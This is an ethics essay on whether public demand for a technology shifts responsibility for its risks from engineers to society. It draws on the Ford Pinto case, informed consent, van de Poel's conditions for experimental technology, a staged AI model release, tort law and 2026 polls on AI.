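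Davis's abstract also lists an argument from "blind forces" among the most important, but none of the seven arguments has that name in the article's body. The closest is the argument from individual helplessness, which holds that a single engineer cannot get her company to adopt sustainable practices that would raise the price of its product, because the market prevents it. Davis concedes that this is sound for many decisions as long as engineers act alone. But a profession can adopt a standard that applies to every employer in the market, and can ask insurers or governments to enforce it. American engineering societies have been writing such technical standards for more than a century. This is a good reply for bridges and boilers, but an engineer in a new industry that has no standards yet may be helpless for years.

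Davis deals with the other four arguments as follows:

- **Many causes.** Most engineering disasters require several independent failures, so it is hard to name "the" cause. Davis answers that sharing out the cost of a disaster need not reduce the blame each person deserves or the duty to explain, which counts against treating responsibility as a fixed quantity.
- **Replaceability.** "If I don't do it, someone else will." A shared code makes a willing replacement harder to find, and whoever does the harmful work is still at fault for it.
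- **Institutional constraint.** Budgets, schedules and superiors leave engineers little freedom. But employers hire engineers for their judgment and often accept their decisions without a deep review. An engineer can also refuse, although the engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger could not prevent it.
- **Neutrality of technology.** People can misuse anything, even scissors. Davis thinks good engineers design against foreseeable misuse, which is partly why scissors today generally lack sharp tips.

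The transfer argument most resembles the argument from helplessness. In a footnote, Davis quotes G. Wiseman's 1980 remark that engineers take themselves too seriously if they expect their ethics to influence "what society decides to do". Davis calls such claims clearly mistaken. But his diagnosis does not fit the transfer argument, which rests on a moral premise rather than on a factual claim like Wiseman's that engineers lack power. Davis also sets aside the extension of the helplessness argument to society as a whole.

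Davis's reply answers the claim that engineers bear no responsibility. If engineers have taken on duties to prevent, investigate and explain failures, society's choice to accept a risk does not remove those duties. The reply does not show that society has no responsibility, and Davis does not try to say whether engineers have taken on too much responsibility or too little.

Defenders of the transfer argument can also compare engineers' responsibility to a promise made to the public. Someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it, so perhaps the public can release engineers. But buying a product does not seem to be a release, because people buy it partly in the belief that the promise still holds.

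According to Davis, engineers take on duties that other people avoid because doing so wins them trust, which has given them a relatively lucrative occupation. It is therefore unfair for an engineer to accept the trust and the salary and then blame public demand after an accident. This argument does not cover the programmers Davis mentions who claim to be "artists rather than engineers". They have not accepted these responsibilities in return for trust and pay, so their duties would have to come from somewhere else.

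### The Ford Pinto

Ross and Athanassoulis illustrate role obligations with the Ford Pinto, a small car that went into production in 1970 with its fuel tank behind the rear axle. The standard account comes from *Pinto Madness*, a 1977 Mother Jones magazine investigation. It reported that Ford's engineers had found in crash tests that rear-end collisions ruptured the fuel system very easily, but that top officials decided to build the car anyway because the assembly-line machinery was already tooled. It put burn deaths at 500 by "conservative estimates".

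Ross and Athanassoulis write that Ford compared the $137 million cost of a redesign with $49.5 million in compensation for victims, and decided against the redesign. They see this as a company overruling its engineers and preventing them from doing what their role required. They also repeat an anonymous Ford engineer's story about Lou Tubben, a colleague who was worried about fuel tanks. Tubben got permission to give a presentation on safer designs, and his boss invited all the company's engineers and the key production planners, but only Tubben and his boss turned up. In this story Tubben took his role as an engineer seriously, but the engineers who stayed away had the same role.

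The two famous figures come from an internal Ford memo, part of which the magazine printed as *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977):

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
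| **Cost of changes to cars and light trucks** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The memo's heading refers to a federal rollover test, not rear-end collisions. The 12.5 million vehicles included those of all manufacturers, not just Ford. The $200,000 was based on the federal regulator's estimate of what a death costs society, not on what Ford expected to pay in court. Ford produced the analysis in 1973 to argue against a proposed regulation. The Pinto had already been on sale for years, so this cannot be the calculation Ford used to choose the car's fuel tank. Ross and Athanassoulis took their details from a web article, *Ford Pinto*, which prints the same figures and concludes that Ford thought it "cheaper just to let their customers burn".

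The law professor Gary Schwartz challenged the standard account in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). The trade publication WardsAuto later used his paper to correct its own reference to exploding Pintos. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a journal article on blame and legal liability, reports the accident rates he discussed. Each year there were 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos, compared with 7.3 per million small cars in general. The Pinto's overall death rate was 8.7% below the average for subcompacts in 1975 and 4.7% below it in 1976.

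The Pinto looks worse in fatal rear-end accidents with fire, the danger that made it notorious. Its rate from 1975 to 1980 was 2.74, about 22% higher than the 2.24 for comparable cars. Schwartz warned against reading much into this. The comparison group included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank in the back, and that made the Pinto look worse. But the later Pintos in the sample had safety modifications, which made it look better. The Chevrolet Vega, a direct rival, passed rear-end crash tests for fuel leakage that the Pinto failed. Overall, the Pinto was probably an ordinary small car with a fuel system that was worse than it had to be.

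Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, used original documents and interviews to argue that Ford never made a "decision" to market an unsafe car. They argue that the Pinto resulted from the routine work of separate parts of the organisation. This makes the problem of many hands harder than the version Davis answers, because even the insiders may not have seen themselves as deciding anything. It also weakens the claim that executives overruled engineers. But an engineer who saw the crash tests could recognise a danger and warn others without first finding out who was in charge of the decision.

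A California jury awarded $127.8 million in damages against Ford in 1978, while an Indiana jury acquitted the company in a criminal trial that the law professor Richard Epstein thought should never have taken place. Neither jury decided what the individual engineers owed to the people who bought the Pinto.

### How much safety to buy

Defenders of the transfer argument can accept that engineers have a role duty and reply that this duty does not determine how much safety society should buy. In the Ford memo, for example, the rollover changes would have cost about $690,000 for each life saved, after subtracting the value of the injuries and vehicle losses they would have prevented. Whether the changes were worth making depends on whether society should spend that much to save a life. Engineers have no special training in that question, and Bazelon would say it is not theirs to decide.

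The law gives this reply some support. Two weeks before the California case went to the jury, the state's Supreme Court clarified in *Baker v. Lull Engineering* the standards for judging a product's design. According to *Polishing up the Pinto*, Schwartz read one of these standards as encouraging manufacturers to weigh a design's risks against its benefits. He believed many companies were still reluctant to do so because juries found such calculations unconscionable.

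The reply seems right about the overall level of safety. Ross and Athanassoulis partly concede this point when they say that individual engineers should not judge alone which risks to manage and which to eliminate. However, they leave that judgment to the profession rather than the public.

Even so, a society that wants to set the level of safety needs engineers to explain what the options are, how dangerous each one is and what it would cost, and then to build what it has chosen. *Ford Pinto* calls the $11 estimate misleading and mentions a confidential document that Ford did not send to Washington. If that document was relevant to the true cost of preventing fires, the regulator was setting the level with less information than Ford had.

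## The case for sharing responsibility on conditions

A patient who agrees to an operation accepts the chance that it will fail, but not a surgeon who hid the failure rate or who leaves halfway through. On the conditional sharing view, public acceptance of a technology can likewise help to justify exposing people to its risks, but only if its makers have met certain conditions, which are hard to specify.

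### Engineering as an experiment on the public

One early version comes from *Ethics in Engineering*, a 1983 textbook by Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger. They treat engineering as an experiment on society, since nobody fully knows what a new product will do until people use it. A later edition, quoted in Fisher and Lightner's *Entering the Social Experiment* (2009), compares engineering with drug testing and stresses that "the experiment is performed on persons, not on inanimate objects".

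Medical researchers need informed consent, so they must tell volunteers what a study might do to them and let them refuse. Martin and Schinzinger similarly want engineers to advise the public as a responsible doctor advises a patient about a drug's side effects, and to respect people's right to decide whether to enter the experiment.

This gives public acceptance moral weight, but it doesn't help the transfer argument much. Ibo van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) reviews three codes for research on human subjects. Under one of them, the Helsinki Declaration, physicians remain responsible for their patients' health even after the patients have consented. So in medical research, where the consent model comes from, consent permits the exposure without ending the doctor's duty of care.

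Fisher and Lightner point out that the comparison with doctors is incomplete, because doctors study how the body works and how it may react to a drug, but engineers do not study how societies react to technologies. An engineer can explain how a bridge might fall down, but has no special training in what a messaging app will do to a school. Fisher and Lightner therefore want laboratory directors to teach graduate engineers about the possible social effects of their research, so that the engineers can inform other people.

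The case for putting conditions on makers is that they expose people to harms nobody can yet describe, whether or not a product launch is called an experiment. *LLMs beyond the lab* (Mollen, 2025) mentions objections that the idea of technology as a social experiment is irrelevant, or that it stretches "experiment" until the word has no analytical value. These objections have merit, because a launch usually has no control group or hypothesis, and nobody stands outside society to run it.

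### Why informed consent breaks down

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes the medical requirement as giving a single non-expert a veto over some interventions. Such a veto works when the treatment affects only that person. A bridge or a power grid affects many people, so if each had a veto, one refusal would stop the project for everyone.

If a project needed the consent of everyone it put at risk, somebody would almost certainly refuse. Suppose 10,000 people live near a planned railway, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of refusing. The chance that everyone agrees is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Residents could also forbid each other's cars and coal fires, and Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that such mutual vetoes would lead to "a society of stalemates".

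Martin and Schinzinger propose a substitute for individual consent when engineers cannot readily identify the people affected. The information that a rational person would need must be widely published in a form people can understand. A group that represents people with similar interests, concerns and exposure then consents on behalf of those affected.

Van de Poel finds two problems with this. First, it is unclear whether the group has to be unanimous. If it does, any member again has a veto, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful that the procedure still counts as informed consent. Second, the information needed for informed consent may not exist. Medical researchers usually know at least what kinds of effects a drug could have, even when they are unsure of the odds, but the risks of a new technology are sometimes simply unknown.

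Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, sets scale aside and still finds important differences between the two fields. Most people agree that the aim of medicine is health, but they disagree about what counts as progress in technology.

She gives the example of people who opposed masts for 3G phones, calling them "games-antennas for addicted consumers". They thought the product was pointless, and they could not have said so on a form that listed only its side effects.

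In medicine, experts estimate the risk and the patient judges whether it is worth taking. Asveld argues that these tasks are harder to separate in technology, because the estimates depend on debatable assumptions about how and where people will use a product. She concludes that technology needs a more extensive procedure than medicine, but one that gives each individual less authority. Lay people should be able to debate a technology's purpose as well as its risks, but their views are advisory.

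That is a realistic account of public consultation, but it leaves dissenters exposed to risks they rejected. A patient can avoid a treatment by refusing it, but a resident who opposes a mast still lives beside it if she loses the argument. Because she did not consent, any justification for exposing her to the risk must rest on something else.

### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Van de Poel replaces consent with a broader test. He starts from four principles of medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy and be just. He then adapts the rules for research on human subjects to experimental technologies, which are those people have little experience operating. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, unlike a bridge of a known design. Nuclear power has run for over fifty years, but its waste must be kept safe for up to 10,000 years, so experience with the waste is still very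 short.

Only one of his conditions names a public body, so the last column of the table is an interpretation and not part of his framework. It assigns each condition to whoever seems able to meet it. "Makers" means engineers and the companies that employ them.

| Principle | Condition | Who could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about risks and benefits | Makers |
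| | 2. Monitoring that also protects privacy | Makers |
| | 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Makers; public bodies can order a stop |
| | 4. Reasonable containment of risks | Makers |
| | 5. Deliberate scaling up, to limit harm and learn more | Makers |
| | 6. Flexible set-up without lock-in | Makers, and public bodies as buyers |
| | 7. No damage to resilience | Mainly public bodies |
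| Doing good | 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefits | Makers argue the case; public bodies judge it |
| | 9. Clear division of responsibilities | Public bodies, with makers |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. Informed subjects | Makers |
| | 11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies | Public bodies |
| | 12. Subjects' influence over the experiment | Makers |
| | 13. Subjects' ability to withdraw | Makers for users; public bodies for others |
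| Justice | 14. Exclusion of vulnerable people, or extra protection or benefit for them | Makers and public bodies |
| | 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Mainly public bodies |
| | 16. Reversible harm, or else compensation | Makers, under public rules |

The conditions are divided according to who can meet them. Makers mostly have those that require control over the technology, such as building an off switch, while public bodies have those that require authority over other people, such as granting democratic approval. The table overstates how much individual engineers control, because managers usually decide how fast to scale up.

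Medical codes require a study's benefits to outweigh its risks. Van de Poel requires only that social benefits be reasonable to expect, since nobody can calculate the ratio of benefits to risks when the risks are unknown. That is fair, but it makes the condition easy to meet, because one can expect some benefit from almost every product.

Democratic approval replaces individual consent. Van de Poel recognises that a majority might demand unacceptable sacrifices from a few people, and he relies on the remaining conditions about autonomy and justice to prevent this.

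His framework addresses when an experiment is acceptable, not who is responsible for harm, but its implications for responsibility are fairly clear. If the makers meet their conditions and a legitimate body approves, that body shares responsibility for the decision to run the risk. The makers are then probably not to blame for harm from the residual risk, but they still have to monitor the technology and stop it if necessary. If they hid a bad test result, they cannot use the approval as a defence, because it was for a safer product than the one they launched.

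The conditions are only prima facie obligations, so stronger moral reasons can override them. Van de Poel does not want anyone to treat them as a checklist, and he expects public debate to play a large part. A company in a hurry may find overriding reasons that suit its own interests, so someone else should judge whether the reasons are good enough.

The textbook chapter *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* offers similar guidelines but adds that makers should ensure that everyone exposed has voluntarily agreed. It acknowledges that even informing everyone may be impossible, and presents the guidelines as ideals. Van de Poel's version is more useful here because it includes guidance for cases where universal agreement can't be reached.

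### Small steps and the power to stop

Van de Poel emphasizes gradual introduction in response to the control dilemma, which David Collingridge formulated in 1980. Early on, people can change a technology easily but do not know its social effects. By the time the effects are clear, society may depend on the technology too much to change it.

Better prediction helps, but it can't eliminate surprises. Van de Poel adds that prediction can draw attention to dramatic but unlikely scenarios, such as "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying robots consume the planet. He prefers to introduce a technology in steps, watch what happens and correct it, an approach he traces to thinkers such as Karl Popper and the political scientist Charles Lindblom.

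Releasing a product in stages can reveal a defect before it harms many people. Suppose an unknown defect seriously harms 1 user in 10,000. A launch to 10 million people would harm about 1,000 of them. A first stage with 5,000 users would have only a 39% chance of producing even one case. With 30,000 users, the chance would be 95%, and the defect would harm three people on average.

If the company hears about only one case in ten, it needs 300,000 users for the same 95% chance of hearing about the defect, and about 30 people suffer. Good monitoring therefore reduces the number of people a company has to endanger to learn about a defect. It achieves little if the company cannot or will not stop when the reports come in.

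Some harms appear only at scale. A navigation app may bother nobody by sending a hundred drivers down a quiet street in a month, but sending ten thousand ruins the street. A small trial would not reveal this, so the monitoring has to continue after the last stage.

Once a technology is in wide use, it may be too late to stop the social experiment it began. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* treats the smartphone as one of the biggest social experiments in history. Apple presented the iPhone in January 2007, and smartphones were nearly everywhere within a decade. Apple could have stopped selling its phone then, but the experiment would have continued because other companies sold smartphones too. Stopping also does not restore the earlier situation, since people may have lost the skills and services they used before.

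Van de Poel anticipates this problem with his condition against lock-in, but companies often make money from the lock-in they would have to avoid. The objection is right that the power to stop can disappear. The best response is to decide earlier whether to stop. Before each expansion, the makers and the approving body should ask whether they could still reverse it, and they should demand the strongest evidence before the step they could not reverse.

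### Hansson's fair system of risks

Van de Poel asks for a fair distribution of hazards and benefits without defining one in detail. Hansson offers a more specific criterion for deciding when something overrides a person's right not to be put at risk by others. He reaches it by proposing a rule, finding a case where it gives a bad result, and revising the rule.

The simplest rule allows a risk whenever the benefit outweighs it, no matter who gets the benefit. Hansson's example of a gas leak in a chemical factory shows the problem with adding up risks and benefits across people in this way. A repairman can fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if he does not, so under this rule he should be sent in. Hansson thinks a rational person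 could still refuse to send him, because doing so may be unfair and infringe his rights.

A stricter rule requires each person's own benefit to outweigh her own risk. This would stop almost all traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's driving. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks. Each driver endangers the others, and all of them gain from being allowed to drive.

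People also exchange risks of different kinds. One person lives beside a factory whose product she never uses but buys the product of a second factory far away. A neighbour of the second factory uses only the first factory's product. Each bears a risk for the other's benefit, so Hansson widens the rule to cover any social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

This would still permit a two-class society in which the upper class could live in safety while the lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's final criterion therefore requires an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage.

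This criterion does not depend directly on whether people accept the risk. A fair system may expose someone who objects, and people can be wronged by an unfair system even if they are content with it. The criterion therefore also covers the child the careful lorry driver killed, since even a small child can benefit from living in a society that allows careful driving.

The family beneath the railway bridge is a harder case because they never take the train. They may, however, benefit from a power station that endangers people in another district. The cheaper bridge could then be part of a fair exchange, but not if the city puts every dangerous project in their district.

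Much depends on how broadly the "system" is defined and what it is compared with. Almost everyone in a rich country gains from technology as a whole, and a careless factory owner could use that fact to excuse nearly anything. People living near a bridge built without a cheap drain may be better off than they would be with no bridge, but worse off than with the bridge they could easily have had. The second comparison seems the right one for judging engineers.

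Hansson calls the criterion preliminary and says it needs specifying. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, judges more generally that work on which risks respect people's rights has produced only philosophical sketches. With a new technology, nobody yet knows who will gain and who will lose, either. Makers therefore need to monitor who is harmed as well as how many.

### A staged AI release, condition by condition

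AI developers sometimes release a model in stages, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it published smaller versions of its language model GPT-2 before larger ones. The company's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes work with the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society group, on using staged release and internal review to reduce the risks of open publication.

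Mollen uses the same four principles as van de Poel to assess tests of language models under real-world conditions, but expressly sets aside the idea of technology as a social experiment. The assessment below extends van de Poel's conditions to a release and is not a finding of either author.

A developer might run a general-purpose model on its own servers and release it first to its staff, then to 1,000 outside testers, then to 100,000 subscribers and finally to everyone. Such a release could meet most of the conditions for avoiding harm, but respecting autonomy would be harder.

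The developer should first learn what it can without involving the public (condition 1), but Mollen explains why that will not be enough. Benchmarks (standardised tests) may test only for abilities that people already know about, and good laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary use. Larger models may also have abilities that smaller ones lack, although researchers dispute how to explain this. Releasing smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, is weaker for this reason, because each stage tests a different model. Releasing the same model to gradually more people avoids this problem.

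Monitoring (2) is easy in one respect, since the developer can keep records of conversations. But the records contain private information, and they reveal little about people who never use the model, such as someone who receives a fraudulent email it wrote. Stopping (3) is possible as long as the model stays on the developer's servers. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with a copy can keep running it.

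To contain the risks (4), the developer could withhold the model's ability to act on other computers until a late stage. The stages count as deliberate scaling up (5) only if the developer could decide after each one not to continue. They don't count if it has already announced the date of the public launch.

Lock-in (6) begins when businesses build their own products on the model. The developer can limit lock-in by making it easy to switch to a competitor. The developer has little control over resilience (7). A hospital that uses the model needs staff who can work without it, and a health ministry is better placed than the developer to insist on this.

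The developer can probably show that some social benefit is reasonable to expect (8), for example in teaching or programming. Dividing responsibilities (9) takes more work. The developer and a business using the model may each assume that the other is checking the model's answers. They should agree in writing before the release on who will check them.

The developer can inform users (10) by publishing its test results and known failures in plain language, but it cannot identify everyone else whom the model might affect. Democratic approval (11) is most clearly missing, because a company's internal review cannot replace it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* reports that OpenAI discussed GPT-2 with researchers, activists and companies that disinformation campaigns might target. Those discussions provided useful advice of the kind Asveld describes, but not democratic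 approval. Sales do not provide it either, and whether demand could amount to public agreement is a separate question.

Outside testers have influence (12) only if their reports can change or delay the release. Users can withdraw (13) by closing their accounts, but a job applicant cannot withdraw if the employer uses the model to sort applications. *Prototype Ethics* (Mollen, 2025) argues that real-world research often cannot uphold informed consent or the right to withdraw without severely altering the practice. Mollen calls for new research ethics and oversight suited to such tests, not for exempting them.

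Excluding children and people in mental distress from the early stages protects them (14), but the developer then learns nothing from those stages about how the model affects these groups. If the developer plans to admit them later, it needs a separate stage with extra protection.

On fair distribution (15), Mollen is concerned about unjust shares of benefits and risks and about the "privatization of AI learning". If the public bears the risk of a test, the company should not keep everything it learns to itself. Publishing what it learned at each stage would give even people who never use the model something in return, which would bring the release closer to Hansson's fair exchange.

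Some harm is irreversible, such as a death after bad medical advice, so the developer should arrange compensation (16) before the first public stage. But the victims are hard to identify. Hansson imagines a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 exposed people from 1.0% to 1.5%. About 15 of them fall ill, but about 10 would have done so anyway, and nobody can tell which. Similarly, if fraud rose by half after an AI release, most victims could not show that the model had caused their loss. A common fund that pays all of them a share would handle this better than requiring each one to prove her case.

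## Does demand for a technology count as consent to its risks?

The three positions first disagree about whether public demand for a technology amounts to consent to its risks. On the transfer view, it does, or comes close enough. On the retention view, engineers would keep their duties even if demand did amount to consent. On the conditional sharing view, demand can justify exposing people to a risk only if they have really agreed to it, so what counts as agreement matters a good deal.

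Consent to a risk seems to require at least these conditions:

1. The person knows about the risk. If nobody knows the odds, the person knows that too.
2. The person has a real alternative and can refuse at a bearable cost.
3. The person who agrees is the one who bears the risk, and agrees to that risk and not just to something connected with it.

Uncertainty does not rule out consent. A test pilot can consent to fly an aircraft even though nobody can say how it will behave, as long as the designers tell her this.

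In his 1748 essay "Of the Original Contract", David Hume rejected some philosophers' claim that people consent to a government by staying in its country. He replied that one might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, when he was carried aboard asleep and his only alternative is to jump into the sea.

The third condition is the hardest for the transfer argument to meet, because wanting cheap electricity is different from agreeing to live under a loose cable. The argument's defenders can plausibly reply that anyone who wants a thing and knows that it comes with a danger has accepted the danger too, just as someone who drinks all evening has accepted the hangover. But this holds only if people can't have the benefit without the danger, and engineers can usually make a product somewhat safer for somewhat more money. Demand could therefore be consent to residual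 risk at most.

### Buying, using, voting and staying silent

Buying comes closest to consent. Someone who buys a hang glider knows that people die hang gliding, could spend the money on something else, and will be the one at risk. A toaster buyer may know that toasters occasionally catch fire, but she assumes hers won't. If it does, and the fire spreads to the flat upstairs, her purchase is no evidence that the neighbour agreed to the risk.

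Using a product is weaker evidence of consent, because people often use what someone else has chosen. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 American adults in the summer of 2026. Among those with jobs, 44% used AI for work and 31% said their job required it, so most people who use AI at work may have little choice.

Users in the same survey seemed to know less than they thought. Respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right on average, about the same as guessing between two answers. Daily users got 49% right, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. The quiz was general and did not measure knowledge of AI's dangers in particular, but it would be odd if people knew those much better.

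Unlike a purchase, which can never commit the neighbour upstairs, a fair vote can bind the people who lose it. But voters choose between candidates who each stand for dozens of policies. In the invented railway case, no politician had campaigned on the bridge's 9.5% chance of an overload.

The philosopher A. John Simmons argued in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) that silence can be a form of consent, for instance when a chairman proposes a meeting time and asks for objections. But the people in the room must know what is going on, have time and a reasonable way to object, and be able to do so without terrible consequences. The public is rarely asked whether it objects to a new technology.

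People can also stay silent about a risk because they are resigned to it. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry about AI is job losses, including his own. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

### Assumption of risk in tort law

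Courts have long dealt with a version of this question in tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. Under the doctrine of assumption of risk, people who willingly face a danger may lose the right to sue over it. Assumption can be express, as when a skydiver signs a waiver, or implied, when a court infers agreement from what the person did. For implied assumption, courts have traditionally required that the person knew of the particular danger, understood it and faced it voluntarily.

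The best-known American example is *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929). A young man fell on The Flopper, a moving-belt ride at Coney Island, and broke his kneecap. Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court wrote that "the timorous may stay at home" and denied him damages, because he had watched other people fall before he got on, and falling was the point of the ride.

Cardozo added that he would have seen the case differently if the dangers had been hidden, or so serious that riders could assume the park had taken precautions against them. This exception covers most of engineering, because people who use trains and other technologies rely on such precautions.

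American law has also become less willing to find consent where people had little choice. In *Farwell v. Boston and Worcester Railroad* (1842), an engine driver lost a hand because a switchman was careless. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts denied him compensation, partly on the ground that his wages already paid him for the danger. (Starr's comparison of miners' wages with their accident rates makes a similar assumption.) In 1939 Congress barred railway companies from using this defence against workers injured through the company's negligence. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital had made a patient sign on admission, partly because people who need treatment are in no position to bargain.

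The defence fails against bystanders for the simpler reason that the defendant must point to something the injured person did, such as getting on the ride or signing the form, and a bystander has done nothing of the kind. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a driver lost control of her nearly new car, allegedly because the drive shaft had come loose, and hit an oncoming vehicle. California's Supreme Court allowed the people in the other vehicle to sue the manufacturer for a defective product. The court thought bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, because a buyer can inspect the car and choose a reputable maker.

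Other people's demand matters in tort law when judges and juries decide whether a company was negligent, because they can consider how useful the activity is and what more safety would have cost. Usefulness is then a reason for calling the risk reasonable, not evidence that the victim agreed to it. The transfer argument confuses reasonable risk with consent. An AI company's terms of service might limit what its subscribers can claim, but they could hardly bind a pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudulent email that a subscriber wrote with the model.

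### Asking people how safe is safe enough

Starr had used accident statistics to infer what risks society accepts. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) tested this by asking people directly, a method known as expressed preference. The 76 participants, recruited through the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, considered 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power.

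Some participants rated each item's benefits to society, and others rated its risks. Participants then judged whether its current risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it should be. "Acceptable" meant good enough given what further safety would cost. In a hypothetical case, someone who gave motorcycles a risk score of 60 and said they should be three times safer would have an acceptable level of 20.

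Participants considered most current risks too high, and there was little systematic relationship between how risky and how beneficial they thought an activity was. If Starr was right that society reaches acceptable balances by trial and error, participants should have been fairly content with the risks they saw, and seen larger benefits where they saw larger risks.

Once the researchers adjusted the risks to the levels that participants called acceptable, a relationship with benefit did appear. Starr seems to have been right that people will tolerate more danger for a greater benefit, but participants saw this pattern only in what they thought society should allow, not in what it had actually allowed. This is close to the worst result for the transfer argument, which depends on the existing risks being the ones people chose.

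The participants also rated the risks on nine characteristics, such as whether people face them voluntarily, how new they are and how well science understands them. The nine reduced to two dimensions, roughly how unfamiliar and involuntary a danger is and how likely an accident is to kill. These dimensions helped predict how much risk participants would accept for a given benefit. Voluntariness, which Starr had singled out, seems to be one of several characteristics that affect how much risk people accept.

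The study's seventy-six participants came from a civic organisation and were not a sample of the American public. They could also say that motorcycles should be three times safer without offering to pay for it. In related research, experts thought nuclear power much less risky than lay people did, and surgery and electric power more risky. Some of the dissatisfaction that Fischhoff and colleagues recorded may therefore rest on factual mistakes. The participants' ratings are not a reasonable basis for a safety standard, but they show that a society can live with risks its members find too high.

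### A billion users and a worried public

AI is a larger test case because so many people use it and pollsters have asked about it so often. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, so if demand counted as consent, few technologies would have had more consent than AI.

American opinion polls give a different picture. Several have asked about the pace of AI development, each with its own answer options. Fox News polled registered voters in December 2025, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives results for all adults from February 2026. The AP-NORC Center, which produced the poll in the Los Angeles Times, asked adults in the run-up to the November 2026 midterm elections. CNBC asked registered voters in October 2026, and UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* summarises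 the results.

| Poll | Answers people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Develop carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Pew Research Center | Too quickly, about right, too slowly, not sure | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | Too fast, about right, too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| CNBC, in UA.News | Pause advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules, or continue so as not to fall behind China | 52% pause, 32% continue |

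A majority appears however the question is worded, though its size varies. But in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults that September, most respondents thought the United States needed AI to compete and had to develop it faster than China. They wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. This is probably the best polling evidence for the transfer argument because it shows real demand for the technology, but the demand is for a more cautious version than the one people have.

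Use of AI and disapproval of it have also grown together. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026 with one from April 2025. The share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Both increases would be unlikely if using AI were a sign of approving of it. In the 2026 poll, 74% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 76% said businesses were not open enough about how they use it, which suggests that people do not feel informed either.

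Many people who use AI are also wary of it. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about it, compared with 50% of all adults. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation extended to AI's heaviest users.

A German survey helps explain how people can use a technology, expect more of it and still not want it. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,100 people. Each participant rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI raises living standards". They rated how likely, risky and useful each development was, and how positive they found it overall.

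Participants thought many of the developments were likely, but also risky, of limited use and of low overall value. Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96% of the variation in overall value between the statements, with benefit having a somewhat stronger influence. Expected likelihood had no significant relation to value. People can therefore expect a technology to arrive without welcoming it, but a company could not tell from its sales alone whether they welcome it or only expect it.

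Attitudes also differ between countries. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2021 study of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, in which Americans, Canadians and Australians mainly expressed concern about AI, while people in India, Brazil and Nigeria were more excited. Anyone who claims that society has accepted AI should probably specify which countries they mean.

### Why a user can reject the collective risk

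People can use AI every day and tell pollsters that it is dangerous without contradicting themselves, though some who do both may be hypocrites.

Suppose an AI tool is worth $200 a year to each of a million people. Each person's use also causes $300 of expected harm a year, say by making fraud easier, spread evenly over the whole million. If everybody uses the tool, each person gains $200 and suffers $300 of harm, and so is $100 worse off. But a person who gives it up loses $200 and reduces the harm to herself by only three hundredths of a cent. Her sensible choice is to keep using the tool and vote for a law that restricts it.

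If a safety rule halved the harm but made the tool slightly less convenient, reducing its value to $180, each person would be $30 better off. All million users would have reason to want the rule, but none could get its benefits by acting alone. Someone applying Starr's method would still count all of them as accepting the risk.

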